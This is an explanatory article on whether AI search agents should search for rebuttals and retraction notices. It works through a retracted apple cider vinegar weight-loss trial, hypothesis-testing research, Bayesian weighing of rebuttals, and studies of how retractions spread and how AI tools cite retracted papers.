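# Should AI search agents be trained to look for rebuttals and corrections?

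## What does it mean for a search agent to look for rebuttals on purpose?

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes its own queries, chooses which results to open, and decides when it has read enough to answer. Its answers depend on the pages it finds, and a page with an error can stay online unchanged long after someone has pointed out the error elsewhere. One proposed remedy is for the agent to search for evidence against its own answer before giving it, for instance by adding "debunked" or "retraction" to the query.

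A weight-loss claim shows what this involves. *Apple cider vinegar for weight management in Lebanese adolescents and young adults* (Abou-Khalil, Andary and El-Hayek, 2024) reported a placebo-controlled trial in which young people with overweight or obesity who drank a little vinegar every day for 12 weeks lost 6 to 8 kilograms on average. The result drew worldwide attention. In September 2025 the publisher, BMJ Group, retracted the paper because statisticians could not replicate the results and found multiple errors in the analysis.

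### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks how much weight apple cider vinegar can help a person lose. The agent might first search for "apple cider vinegar weight loss study" and get back a ranked list of results. In the runs behind *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which used a fixed collection of documents, each search returned five results, with only a title and a 500-character preview for each. The agent could open any result but received only the first 6,000 characters. It had up to 20 rounds, after which it was given a final request without search tools and had to answer.

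The agent might well open The Conversation's *An apple cider vinegar drink a day?*, published the day the trial was released. The article gives the figure of 6 to 8 kilograms and some sensible cautions (the participants were all between 12 and 25, and the paper did not report whether anyone had dropped out), but it does not mention the retraction. The agent now has a draft answer, which is the answer it would give if it stopped searching here.

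Next it reformulates the query using what it has read. The article mentions Lebanon, a placebo and a 12-week period, so the second query might be "apple cider vinegar Lebanon placebo trial 12 weeks". That could bring up the trial itself and a nearly word-for-word copy of *An apple cider vinegar drink a day?* on the website Healthy Food. The three pages agree, so the agent stops and answers "6 to 8 kilograms". It has read the pages correctly, but all three rest on one trial, and the republished article is an echo, a page that repeats a claim without adding evidence.

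Real agents work in a broadly similar way. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to an open research search service in the second half of 2025. Nearly half of the sessions consisted of a single query. Of the sessions with more than one query, about 90% had ten or fewer, and the next query usually followed within a minute. When agents changed a query, 37% of the changes moved to another side of the same topic, 32% nearly repeated the previous query, 22% narrowed the search, and only 9% broadened it.

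On average, 54% of the new words that agents added to their queries had already appeared in documents from earlier searches. Ning and colleagues warn that this overlap does not prove that the documents prompted the words. If they often do, an agent in the vinegar example that has read only pages from before the retraction will not pick up the word "retraction" from them. The logs don't show how often agents search for evidence against their own answers, because the four labels describe how a query differs from the one before it, and a narrower query can look for support or for contradiction. The service also searched fixed snapshots of the web, so it could not return any notice published after the snapshot.

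### What the training rewards

Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training adjusts it toward the tries that score well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, built around a small published agent called Search-R1. The model thinks, searches, reads and answers, and a program then compares the final answer with the one on file, giving partial credit for overlapping words. If τ is the trajectory (the full record of the run: queries, results, pages opened, answer), *a* the final answer and *a\** the answer on file, the reward is

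R(τ) = s(*a*, *a\**),

where s is the matching score. Everything in the trajectory except the final answer drops out.

Some training recipes add conditions to the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains an agent to search the open web and uses a second language model to grade its answers from 0 to 1. The agent must make at least two successful tool calls to earn any positive reward, badly formed calls can reduce the score by up to half, and a run that uses up its budget without answering loses a tenth of a point. These conditions concern the number and form of the calls, so an agent that searches twice for pages supporting its draft answer meets them just as well as one that searches once for support and once for rebuttals.

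If an agent's draft answer is right, looking for a retraction and finding none earns the same reward as never looking, because the final answer is the same. Checking increases the reward only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one and the reference answer is up to date. If someone had written the vinegar question in early 2024 with "6 to 8 kilograms" as the correct answer, training would have pushed the agent away from the retraction notice.

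A reward can also discourage checking outright. *AutoSearch* (2026) defines the best search depth as the smallest number of steps after which the agent can answer correctly, and it lowers the reward for stopping before or after that point. An agent that takes extra steps to check a draft that is already right therefore gets a lower reward.

### Rebuttals and corrections

What the agent should look for depends on the difference between a rebuttal and a correction. A rebuttal is any published argument or evidence that a claim is wrong, whether or not it is right. A correction is a notice from the publisher or author that fixes or withdraws a claim, such as an erratum, a retraction, or an editor's note.

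A rebuttal can appear long before a retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025), the research integrity consultant James Heathers published a critique of the trial in May 2024, two months after it appeared in the journal. Heathers argued that the experimental groups were so alike in age, height and weight that they were unlikely to have been assigned at random. The journal received a letter from Heathers and two other critics in June 2024 and printed it in February 2025. In December 2024, it printed a letter in which two of the trial's three authors defended their methods. The retraction is dated 23 September 2025, so for about sixteen months an agent could have found a rebuttal but no retraction.

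Some rebuttals never lead to a correction, and journals intend this. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reserves corrections for errors of fact and sends matters of debate to letters, forums or new publications. An agent that looks only for official notices will miss even strong objections of that sort.

### Six kinds of disconfirming query

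A disconfirming query is meant to find evidence against the claim or answer that the agent currently favours. A neutral query doesn't favour or oppose any answer, though it may still turn up contrary evidence. For example, the neutral query "apple cider vinegar weight loss" can lead to Cleveland Clinic's *Can apple cider vinegar help with weight loss?*, which calls most of the drink's supposed benefits unproven. At least six different practices are called searching for the other side, and they suit different documents.

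| Kind of query | Sample query |
|---|---|
| Words of rejection | apple cider vinegar weight loss debunked |
| Words for official notices | apple cider vinegar weight loss trial retraction |
| The claim negated | apple cider vinegar does not cause weight loss |
| A rival answer named | apple cider vinegar weight loss 1 kg |
| The draft answer added to the question | how much weight can apple cider vinegar help a person lose 6–8 kg |
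| One condition checked | Abou-Khalil apple cider vinegar trial registration |

Searching with words of rejection is a good way to find critics who argue from outside. On the blog Science-Based Medicine, for example, the pharmacist Scott Gavura calculated that losing 6 to 8 kilograms in 12 weeks requires a deficit of 500 to 700 kilocalories a day, and he knew of no mechanism by which a spoonful of vinegar could produce one. He didn't need the trial's data to make that argument, and it would have been just as good before the retraction. Words for official notices are better suited to finding BMJ Group's announcement and news reports of it, such as *Study claiming weight-loss benefits of apple cider vinegar retracted* (Sankaran, 2025). An agent can also search for the negated claim without guessing whether anyone has formally withdrawn the original, and this may turn up studies that found no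 effect and never mention the disputed trial.

An agent that names a rival answer and searches for it is looking for counter-evidence, meaning a document that supports an answer other than the one the agent favours. The vinegar case shows why an agent needs this search as well as a search for retractions. The retraction removes a reason for believing "6 to 8 kilograms" but leaves open how much weight, if any, vinegar takes off. *Vinegar Consumption and Health* (Shahmohammadi, Amiri Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier meta-analyses and estimated a loss of about 1 kilogram. The trials behind the review date from 2004 to 2023, so the retracted trial did not affect that figure, although the introduction cites it without noting the retraction. By contrast, *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans* (Castagna, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) reported a difference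 of 7.45 kilograms, but it was published four days before the retraction and included the later-retracted trial among its ten studies. An agent has to think of a rival answer before it can search for one, and the literature may contain several.

Adding the draft answer to the question looks less like a search for rebuttals, since the query contains no negative word. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a system built around this method. When asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the system drafted the answer Collin Roesler. It then searched for the original question, the question with "Collin Roesler" added, and the name alone. These searches turned up a list of winners with Annick Bricaud as the 2018 recipient, and the system changed its answer. Huang and Deng expect such queries to return support for the draft answer as well as contradictions. In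 the vinegar example, "6–8 kg" would match critics who quote the figure to attack it, but also every page that merely repeats it.

The last kind tests one condition that the answer must meet. *FALCA* (2026) uses a second agent, the Falsifier, to look for a requirement of the question that a candidate answer violates. *FineVerify* (2026) splits a question into separate statements and searches on each of them with the candidate answer filled in. Both methods suit puzzle-like questions, which list the conditions to check. Health questions rarely do, so the agent would have to supply its own conditions, such as whether the researchers registered their trial in advance. The dietitian Duane Mellor had complained of the missing registration statement well before the retraction, and BMJ Group later gave the lack of registration as one of its reasons. A search on that condition might have exposed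 a problem before there was any official notice. However, a search that found nothing would have been weaker evidence than Mellor's comment. The Falsifier's instructions likewise require it to distinguish a hard contradiction from missing evidence.

### What is not a search for rebuttals

An agent can follow good research practice by reading the primary source, the document that settles a question first-hand, and still miss a retraction. If the question is what the trial reported, the primary source is the paper by Abou-Khalil and colleagues. A copy saved in January 2024 predates the retraction by twenty months, so an agent could read all of it and become more confident in the wrong answer. If the question is whether the paper still stands, the primary source is the retraction notice. Looking for the primary source and looking for rebuttals then lead to the same document, but the agent first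 has to think to ask whether the paper still stands.

Re-reading is different again. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent with a tool called "verify", which checks a claim against documents that the agent has already found. This can catch a misquoted number or an overlooked sentence. It would not have helped with the three vinegar pages, which the agent had understood perfectly well. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) contains two instructions that fall on either side of this line. One requires the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". The other requires it to open and read at least one source for each candidate answer it has seen, which it can often do from the results already on its list. (Whether either instruction improves the answers is a separate matter.)

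Finally, one can ask a model to reconsider its answer without searching. In one step of *MAVEN* (2026), a system of several cooperating models, one model defends its draft against a reviewer's questions "without conducting any new external information retrieval". This may expose faulty reasoning, but it is a poor way to discover a retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 high-profile retracted articles. Going by title and abstract, the models said that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. Newer models may well recall more retractions, but no model can recall a notice published after its training data ends.

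### Accuracy, cost and manipulation

The argument for disconfirming queries is that they make answers more accurate. The agent in the example would have answered better had it found BMJ Group's notice. But a rebuttal can itself be wrong. The trial authors' letter of December 2024 was a rebuttal of their critics, and an agent that started with Heathers's analysis and looked for rebuttals of it could have found that letter and wrongly dropped a sound objection. A false alarm like this happens when the agent finds a rebuttal of a true claim. More searching improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

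Looking for rebuttals also takes more computation and time. Huang and Deng's method adds two or three searches and one model call per question to a baseline of one search and one call. Changing the angle of a search takes longer than repeating it. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, the median wait was 14 seconds for a query on another side of the topic and 6 seconds for a near-repeat. An agent that checks every draft does this extra work even on questions it already had right, which will be most of the easy ones.

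Manipulation is harder to quantify. If an agent habitually adds "debunked" to a topic, outsiders can predict the query and publish pages to match it. A company selling a rival diet product could use this to attack a true claim as easily as a false one. An official notice is harder to fake because it should appear on the publisher's own site, but a page that merely announces a retraction is as easy to write as any other page.

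## When should the result of such a search change the agent's mind?

The idea of testing a belief by trying to refute it long predates search agents. In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, Karl Popper (1957) argued that people can find confirmations of almost any theory if they look for them. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also used the theory to interpret each earlier case, and had then counted that case as further support.

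Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during the 1919 eclipse, and finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that supporting evidence should count only when it comes from a serious but unsuccessful attempt to refute the theory. By that standard, the three agreeing pages about apple cider vinegar gave the agent little reason for confidence, because it had not tried to refute the claim.

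### Wason's number task

The psychologist Peter Wason turned Popper's advice into an experiment. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

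One student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted the rule, and she announced that it was to start with any number and add two each time. She was wrong, but only a set that didn't rise in twos, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown her that.

Only six students gave the right rule at their first announcement. Another 22 gave a wrong rule, and one student never announced any. On average, the six had tried eight sets before announcing a rule, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Wason also compared how many sets conflicted with the reasons students gave for choosing them and how many agreed. The average ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22.

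Later studies have found similar success rates. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) puts them at about 20% on the first attempt. Telling people to look for disconfirming cases has had mixed results. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, this instruction helped in a card game but not in the original number task. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the number task to language models.

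In their own experiment, with 180 people, they instead taught one group a procedure for listing the properties of 2, 4, 6, writing down the opposite of each, and building new sets from the opposites. In this group, 78% found the rule within three attempts, compared with 37% of people without training and 38% of those who only listed the properties. The group trained in opposites tried fewer sets before announcing each guess than the untrained group, so the improvement came from choosing better tests rather than running more.

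### Looking for support can also refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that Wason's task is a special case. The students' guesses were narrower than the true rule, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. Suppose the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers". A student who guessed "rising in twos" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have been told no, which would have refuted the guess. Sets that don't rise in twos could not have refuted it, because none of them are consecutive even numbers.

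Testing the cases a hypothesis picks out is often a quicker way to refute it than testing the cases it leaves out. Klayman and Ha showed that this holds when what is being predicted is fairly rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 10 people, six of whom have it. The hypothesis is then wrong about four people it picked and four it missed. Checking one of the 10 at random exposes a mistake 40% of the time, while checking one of the other 990 does so only 0.4% of the time. In general, if the share of people the hypothesis picks out equals the share *p* who have the disease, checking someone it picked is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute it as checking someone it didn't, which is 99 times here.

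Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish between disconfirmation as a goal and disconfirmation as a search method. An agent can have the goal without using negative words in its queries. A search for the vinegar trial's exact title looks like a search for support, but it could bring up the journal's page for the paper, which should show the retraction. A query with "debunked" in it might return only articles that dispute some other claim about vinegar.

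### What makes a search a severe test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo writes in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it false if and only if it is false. Mayo adds in a footnote that a sincere attempt to find flaws isn't enough. Putting "debunked" in a query shows at most that the agent made such an attempt.

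Such a query can fail as a test in two ways. It may find nothing even though the claim is false, as a search for a retraction of the vinegar trial would have before September 2025. It may also find a rebuttal whether or not the claim is true, which can easily happen on a topic where somebody disputes almost every claim.

In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) reject Mayo's way of calculating severity, but they ask two similar questions about an experiment, whether it is likely to yield strong evidence and whether its design limits the chance of misleading evidence. For a search agent, the answers depend on how often a search finds a rebuttal when the claim is false and how often it finds one when the claim is true.

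The second rate would be zero in Wason's task, where the experimenter never makes a mistake and a single conflicting answer disproves the hypothesis. Web pages are less reliable. Klayman and Ha point out that when feedback contains errors, a falsification is only some evidence against the hypothesis, and a confirmation also has some value. The agent therefore needs to know how much a rebuttal should change its confidence.

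### An invented example

Suppose an agent has drafted 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. A neutral search finds a rebuttal for 10% of the false claims and 1% of the true ones. A disconfirming search finds one for 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. These numbers are invented, and the real rates will vary by topic.

The neutral search finds rebuttals of 20 false claims and 8 true ones. If the agent knows only that this search found a rebuttal of a claim, the chance that the claim is true is 8 in 28, or 29%. The disconfirming search finds rebuttals of 120 false claims and 80 true ones, so the chance is 80 in 200, or 40%.

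Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds that the claim is true after a rebuttal = odds before ÷ (rate of rebuttals if false / rate of rebuttals if true)

The odds before searching are 4 to 1. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 10 for the neutral search and 6 for the disconfirming search. Dividing 4 by 10 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%, and dividing 4 by 6 gives odds of 0.67 to 1, or 40%.

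| | Neutral search | Disconfirming search | Disconfirming search with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal found if the claim is false | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Rebuttal found if the claim is true | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that the claim is true after a rebuttal | 29% | 40% | 73% |
| Chance that the claim is true after no rebuttal | 81% | 90% | 86% |
| Right verdicts if the agent rejects every rebutted claim | 81.2% | 84% | 60% |
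| Right verdicts if the agent weighs the rebuttal correctly | 81.2% | 84% | 80% |

With these numbers, a rebuttal that the agent searched for is weaker evidence than one it found by chance, because searching multiplied the rebuttals found against false claims by six and those found against true claims by ten. This is a reasonable default for queries with words like "debunked", which select pages that oppose a claim, whether or not their arguments are good. If a better query increased the rebuttals found against false claims by the larger factor, those rebuttals would be stronger evidence than ones found by chance.

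Finding no rebuttal should usually make the agent more confident in the claim. The neutral search misses 90% of the false claims, so finding nothing raises the chance that the claim is true only from 80% to 81%. The disconfirming search misses only 40% of them, so finding nothing raises the chance to 90%. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that some arguments from missing evidence are legitimate on probabilistic grounds, though some textbooks treat them all as fallacies. Finding nothing supports a claim only if that result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a claim is so new that nobody has had time to answer it, finding nothing is about equally likely either way, and the agent should ignore the result.

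The disconfirming search is more useful, although each rebuttal it finds is weaker evidence. An agent that never searches and accepts all its drafts is right 80% of the time. If it instead rejects every claim for which it finds a rebuttal, the agent gains 20 correct verdicts per thousand claims and loses 8 with the neutral search, for an accuracy of 81.2%. With the disconfirming search, it gains 120 and loses 80, for an accuracy of 84%.

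### Why false alarms decide the matter

Now suppose that the disconfirming search turns up rebuttals for 40% of the true claims instead of 10%, perhaps because the topic is controversial or because someone has planted pages. The search still finds rebuttals for 120 false claims, but now also for 320 true ones. An agent that rejects every claim for which it finds a rebuttal is right only 60% of the time, so it would have done much better without searching.

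An agent that weighs the rebuttal correctly avoids this loss. Of the 440 rebutted claims, 320 are true, so each still has a 73% chance of being true and the agent keeps it. The search therefore corrects no answers, and the agent is right 80% of the time, just as if it had never searched. The search might still be useful, since the agent can investigate the rebutted claims further or express less confidence in them than in the others, which have an 86% chance of being true.

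A rebuttal should reverse the agent's verdict only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds that the claim is true, which are 4 to 1 here. Ratios of 10 and 6 are high enough, but a search that flags 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones has a ratio of only 1.5. With four true claims for every false one, each extra percentage point of false alarms loses the agent eight right verdicts per thousand claims, while each extra point of detection gains it two. If the agent rejects every claim the search flags, a search that catches 60% of false claims therefore breaks even with never searching at a false alarm rate of 15%. For a search that catches every false claim, the break-even rate is 25%.

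The better an agent's drafts are, the more careful it has to be with rebuttals. Suppose an agent whose drafts are right 95% of the time uses the original disconfirming search, with its rates of 60% and 10%. Rejecting a draft whenever the search finds a rebuttal would reduce the agent's accuracy to 88.5%. This policy improves accuracy only if fewer than about 86% of the drafts are right. An agent that learned to trust rebuttals on hard questions could therefore become less accurate on easy ones.

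The example also counts every rejected false claim as a success, which is generous because the user still needs the right answer, as in the vinegar case. If the agent finds the right answer for only half of the false claims it rejects, the disconfirming search gains 60 answers per thousand instead of 120. It still loses 80, so its accuracy falls to 78%.

### Repeated searches and better evidence

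An agent can also create false alarms by searching until it finds a rebuttal. If each search for rebuttals has a 10% chance of finding one against a true claim, and the searches are independent, five searches have a 41% chance of finding at least one. Real searches on the same topic overlap, so the increase would normally be smaller.

Statisticians disagree about how to treat evidence gathered in this way. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that a Bayesian assessment of given data does not depend on whether the researcher had planned to stop at a convenient moment. Mayo objects that this ignores how often the whole procedure would have produced misleading evidence. Both views lead to much the same practical advice for a search agent that keeps a full record. If four disconfirming searches find nothing and a fifth finds a rebuttal, Bayes' rule applied to all five (again treating them as independent)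 gives the claim a 94% chance of being true. On Mayo's view, the 41% chance of a false alarm is a good reason not to give much weight to the one hit. Both sides would call it a mistake to forget the four empty searches and treat the rebuttal as the result of a single search.

All these calculations treat a rebuttal as something the agent either finds or doesn't. But the agent can also read the page, and the contents may matter far more than the query that led to it. A publisher would be very unlikely to post a retraction notice on its own site if the paper were still in good standing. BMJ Group's notice should therefore change the agent's mind about whether the vinegar trial still stands, however the agent found it. A blog post with "debunked" in the title and no argument could exist just as easily if the claim were true, so it should hardly change the agent's mind.

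## Are corrections harder to find than the claims they correct?

In the invented example, a disconfirming search found a rebuttal for 60% of the false claims. The real share has a ceiling, since an agent can't find a correction that nobody has written. Once a correction exists, the search engine still has to return it and the agent has to understand it, so

share of false claims caught = share that have a correction × share of those corrections that the search returns × share of those that the agent reads correctly.

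If half of false claims have a correction, the search returns half of those corrections, and the agent reads 80% of the returned corrections correctly, the agent catches only 20% of false claims. The same reasoning applies to every kind of rebuttal, but official corrections are easier to count. Most counts come from science, where the website Retraction Watch keeps a dated database of retractions.

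### Corrections arrive late

In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used that database to collect 582 retracted papers on tumours of the brain and spinal cord. The median time from publication to retraction was 805.5 days, or about 2.2 years, and a quarter of the papers took at least 4.7 years to be retracted. The vinegar trial was retracted after about 18 months. These figures leave out faulty papers that journals have not yet retracted, so they probably understate the typical wait. Also, 81% of the retractions involved misconduct, and honest errors may take more or less time to surface.

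Retracted papers get most of their attention before they are retracted. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) compared 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 unretracted ones, matched by journal, publication year, number of authors and the authors' citation record. In the six months after publication, the papers that were later retracted received more mentions on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. Their lead over the matched papers was proportionally larger in the news and reference works than on social media. Interest had usually faded by the time of the retraction, and 93.6% of the retracted papers received no mentions in the month before it.

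A retraction therefore does little to limit the spread of a claim, because articles about the claim are already online. But Peng and colleagues found that retracted papers also received more mentions than the matched papers in the six months after retraction, and that this extra discussion was mostly about the retraction. Many retractions thus create new pages that a search agent could find years later. The study only counted mentions, so it doesn't show whether the old articles or the new pages rank higher for a given query.

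The pattern is similar on social media, where *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) counted an average of 7.09 original tweets per retracted paper and 5.64 per comparison paper. Some of these tweets are early rebuttals. Peng and colleagues had annotators label tweets that expressed doubt or criticism, and these made up a larger share of the discussion for papers that were later retracted. However, *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that only a small and selective group of users takes part in such critical discussion.

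### Later papers seldom mention the problem

A search engine that ranks pages by links or citations will favour the original claim if people keep linking to it or citing it. Three large projects repeated the experiments in 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared how often those papers were cited. Papers whose results did not hold up received about 16 more citations a year than the others, and the gap did not close after the failures became public.

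Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked how later papers cited a sample of 34 findings that had failed to replicate. Only 12% of these citations acknowledged the failure. If an agent opens five such papers at random, and each has an independent 12% chance of mentioning the failed replication, the agent has a 47% chance of learning about it. If all five papers predate the replication, the chance is zero.

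The results of a larger study are somewhat more hopeful. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) estimated how many citations 228 psychology papers would have received if they had not failed to replicate. The actual numbers were 14% lower on average, about 21 citations a year instead of 24, and the decline grew over time. They caution that other developments in the field could have contributed. The two studies are compatible, because a paper can lose some citations and still have more than other papers. For an agent, the 12% figure matters more than the 14% decline, because having slightly fewer citing papers doesn't help if most of them still present the finding as sound.

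Retraction is a much clearer signal than a failed replication, but retracted papers also continue to be cited. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covered 408 retracted documents with a total of 5,693 citations, 47.2% of which came at least a year after the retraction. Of the 515 cited tumour papers in Gao and colleagues' collection, 462 were cited after retraction, and 182 were cited more often after it than before. Some citing authors will have finished writing before the retraction, and others will have cited the paper to criticise it. The nursing count of later citations leaves out those from the year of retraction, which avoids much of the first problem.

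Retractions seem easier to find when the retracted paper is well known. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose significantly more of their citations on retraction than less cited ones. An agent is therefore less likely to learn of an obscure paper's retraction by chance, so it has more reason to check for one deliberately.

### The correction is on a different page

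Journals often publish a retraction notice as a separate document, so an agent that opens the original paper will miss the retraction unless the paper is marked as retracted. Publishers usually mark it. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, a review of 108 retracted studies, found a watermark on 93.5% of them. The review included only studies with a public retraction notice, so it could not count papers that had disappeared without explanation.

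Language models are much more likely to recognise a retraction when the article is visibly marked. Thelwall assembled a set of supposedly sound articles to test for false alarms, but three retracted ones got in by accident, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full texts, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. They had missed most retractions when given unmarked titles and abstracts. Three articles are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that opening the publisher's current page may help more than an extra query with "debunked" in it.

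Other kinds of counter-evidence leave no such mark on the original paper. A failed replication is normally a new paper by other people, often in another journal. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists several reasons people keep citing retracted work, including unclear marking, hard-to-find notices and databases that don't index the retraction.

Sometimes a publisher changes the original article without notice. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* describes a journal that replaced a faulty image and added a correction notice only months later, after the researchers had complained. Until then, an agent could have found two versions of the article with different images and no explanation for the difference.

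### Copies stay as they were

A publisher can mark its own page, but not saved copies or news articles like the two about the vinegar trial. Thelwall points out that a Wikipedia article that relies on a retracted paper can mislead readers in the same way. Such pages can also push the publisher's page down an agent's list of results.

The harder cases are works that build on a retracted paper without repeating it word for word. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) traces chains of citations and finds that retracted papers do more harm to papers that cite them indirectly, through another paper, than to those that cite them directly. The meta-analysis of vinegar trials that included the retracted one is the first link in such a chain. An agent that searches for a retraction of the meta-analysis will find nothing, because the problem is in one of its ten studies.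 The agent would have to check each study.

### Most known problems lead to no correction

Many errors have no correction to find. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 articles on a type of brain haemorrhage that had problems with their images. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of them, retracted 19, issued expressions of concern about seven and labelled five as under investigation. They had taken no public action on at least 157 articles, or 65%.

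The researchers' own reports prompted 46 of the 55 corrections and 16 of the 19 retractions. Without those reports, a search for official notices would have found only 9 corrections and 3 retractions. Corrections were also uncommon in a larger sample. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 publications discussed on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them.

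Neither figure is the share of all false claims that have a correction. The researchers found these articles because somebody had looked closely at them. Errors that nobody has noticed would lower the share, and nobody knows how many there are. On the other hand, some of the complaints may have been mistaken or too minor to need a correction. Still, for most of those 17,000 publications, an agent could have found a comment but no correction.

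### Fact-checks that a fact-check search misses

Fact-checking organisations publish verdicts on claims from politics, the news and social media. Google has for years offered a search tool that covers only their work, which an agent could consult. Yang, Christensen and colleagues tested the tool in December 2022 with 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 (*Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?*, 2024). It returned no results for 842 claims, one for 101, and two or more for 57.

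At first sight this looks like evidence that most false claims never get a fact-check. But Yang and colleagues had taken all 1,000 claims from a collection of fact-checks by Poynter and Snopes, so at least one organisation had already examined each claim. The tool simply failed to return the check. Its database may not have contained it, or the wording may not have matched. (Slightly different versions of the same claim often brought up different results.)

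Of the 289 English-language results the tool did return, human coders judged 273 relevant, and about 92% of those carried a verdict of false or partly false. A hit was therefore quite informative, and an empty result meant very little. But Yang and colleagues tested only false claims, so their figures don't show how often the tool would have returned a misleading hit for a true one.

Fact-checks have lost some of their prominence since that test. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing fact-check labels in its ordinary search results. The labels had shown a claim and its verdict directly below the link, using ClaimReview, a standard format that publishers use to make their fact-checks machine-readable. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its programme with outside fact-checkers in the United States and move to Community Notes, where users write and rate the corrections.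 These notes appear on the post itself, so an agent that finds the same claim on another website may never see them.

Registries can also record verdicts incorrectly. In March 2026 the British charity Full Fact checked a story that the prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK for saying the country had "lost its moral compass". The web address of the check contains the word "false", but CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a public database of fact-checks, lists the story's veracity as "not verifiable". An agent that read only the database entry would get the wrong verdict, so it should open the check itself.

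### What AI systems do with retracted papers

An AI system may ignore a correction even when it is old, official and easy to look up. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

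The retraction was more than nine years old, so delay can't explain the Wansink answer. Of the paper's 94 citations, 19 came after it was retracted, and 60 of the immunology paper's 529 citations came after its own retraction. These two examples were chosen, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that the problem persisted in late 2026.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. Each tool was asked five questions about each article, starting with an overview of the topic and ending with whether the journal had retracted the article and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any.

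The topic overviews are the closest to ordinary use, because the user gives no hint that anything is wrong. Microsoft Copilot included a retracted article without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8 of 15. A low count does not prove that a tool checked for retractions, because it could also avoid the error by never mentioning the article. Hammer suggests that the research tools may have done badly because several rely on fixed databases that are not regularly updated from services that record retractions. If so, better queries would not have helped, because the retraction was missing from the databases the tools searched.

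In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay found a similar divide with a retracted 2020 study of mentorship in academic careers. (A RAG system retrieves documents and has a language model write an answer from them.) Tay turned the study's title into a question and gave it to several tools. Deep-research tools that search the open web flagged the retraction, as did Ai2 ScholarQA and one mode of Elicit. SciSpace, Undermind, scite's assistant and Primo's research assistant summarised the study with no warning. The retraction was widely publicised, so this was an easy test for a tool with web access.

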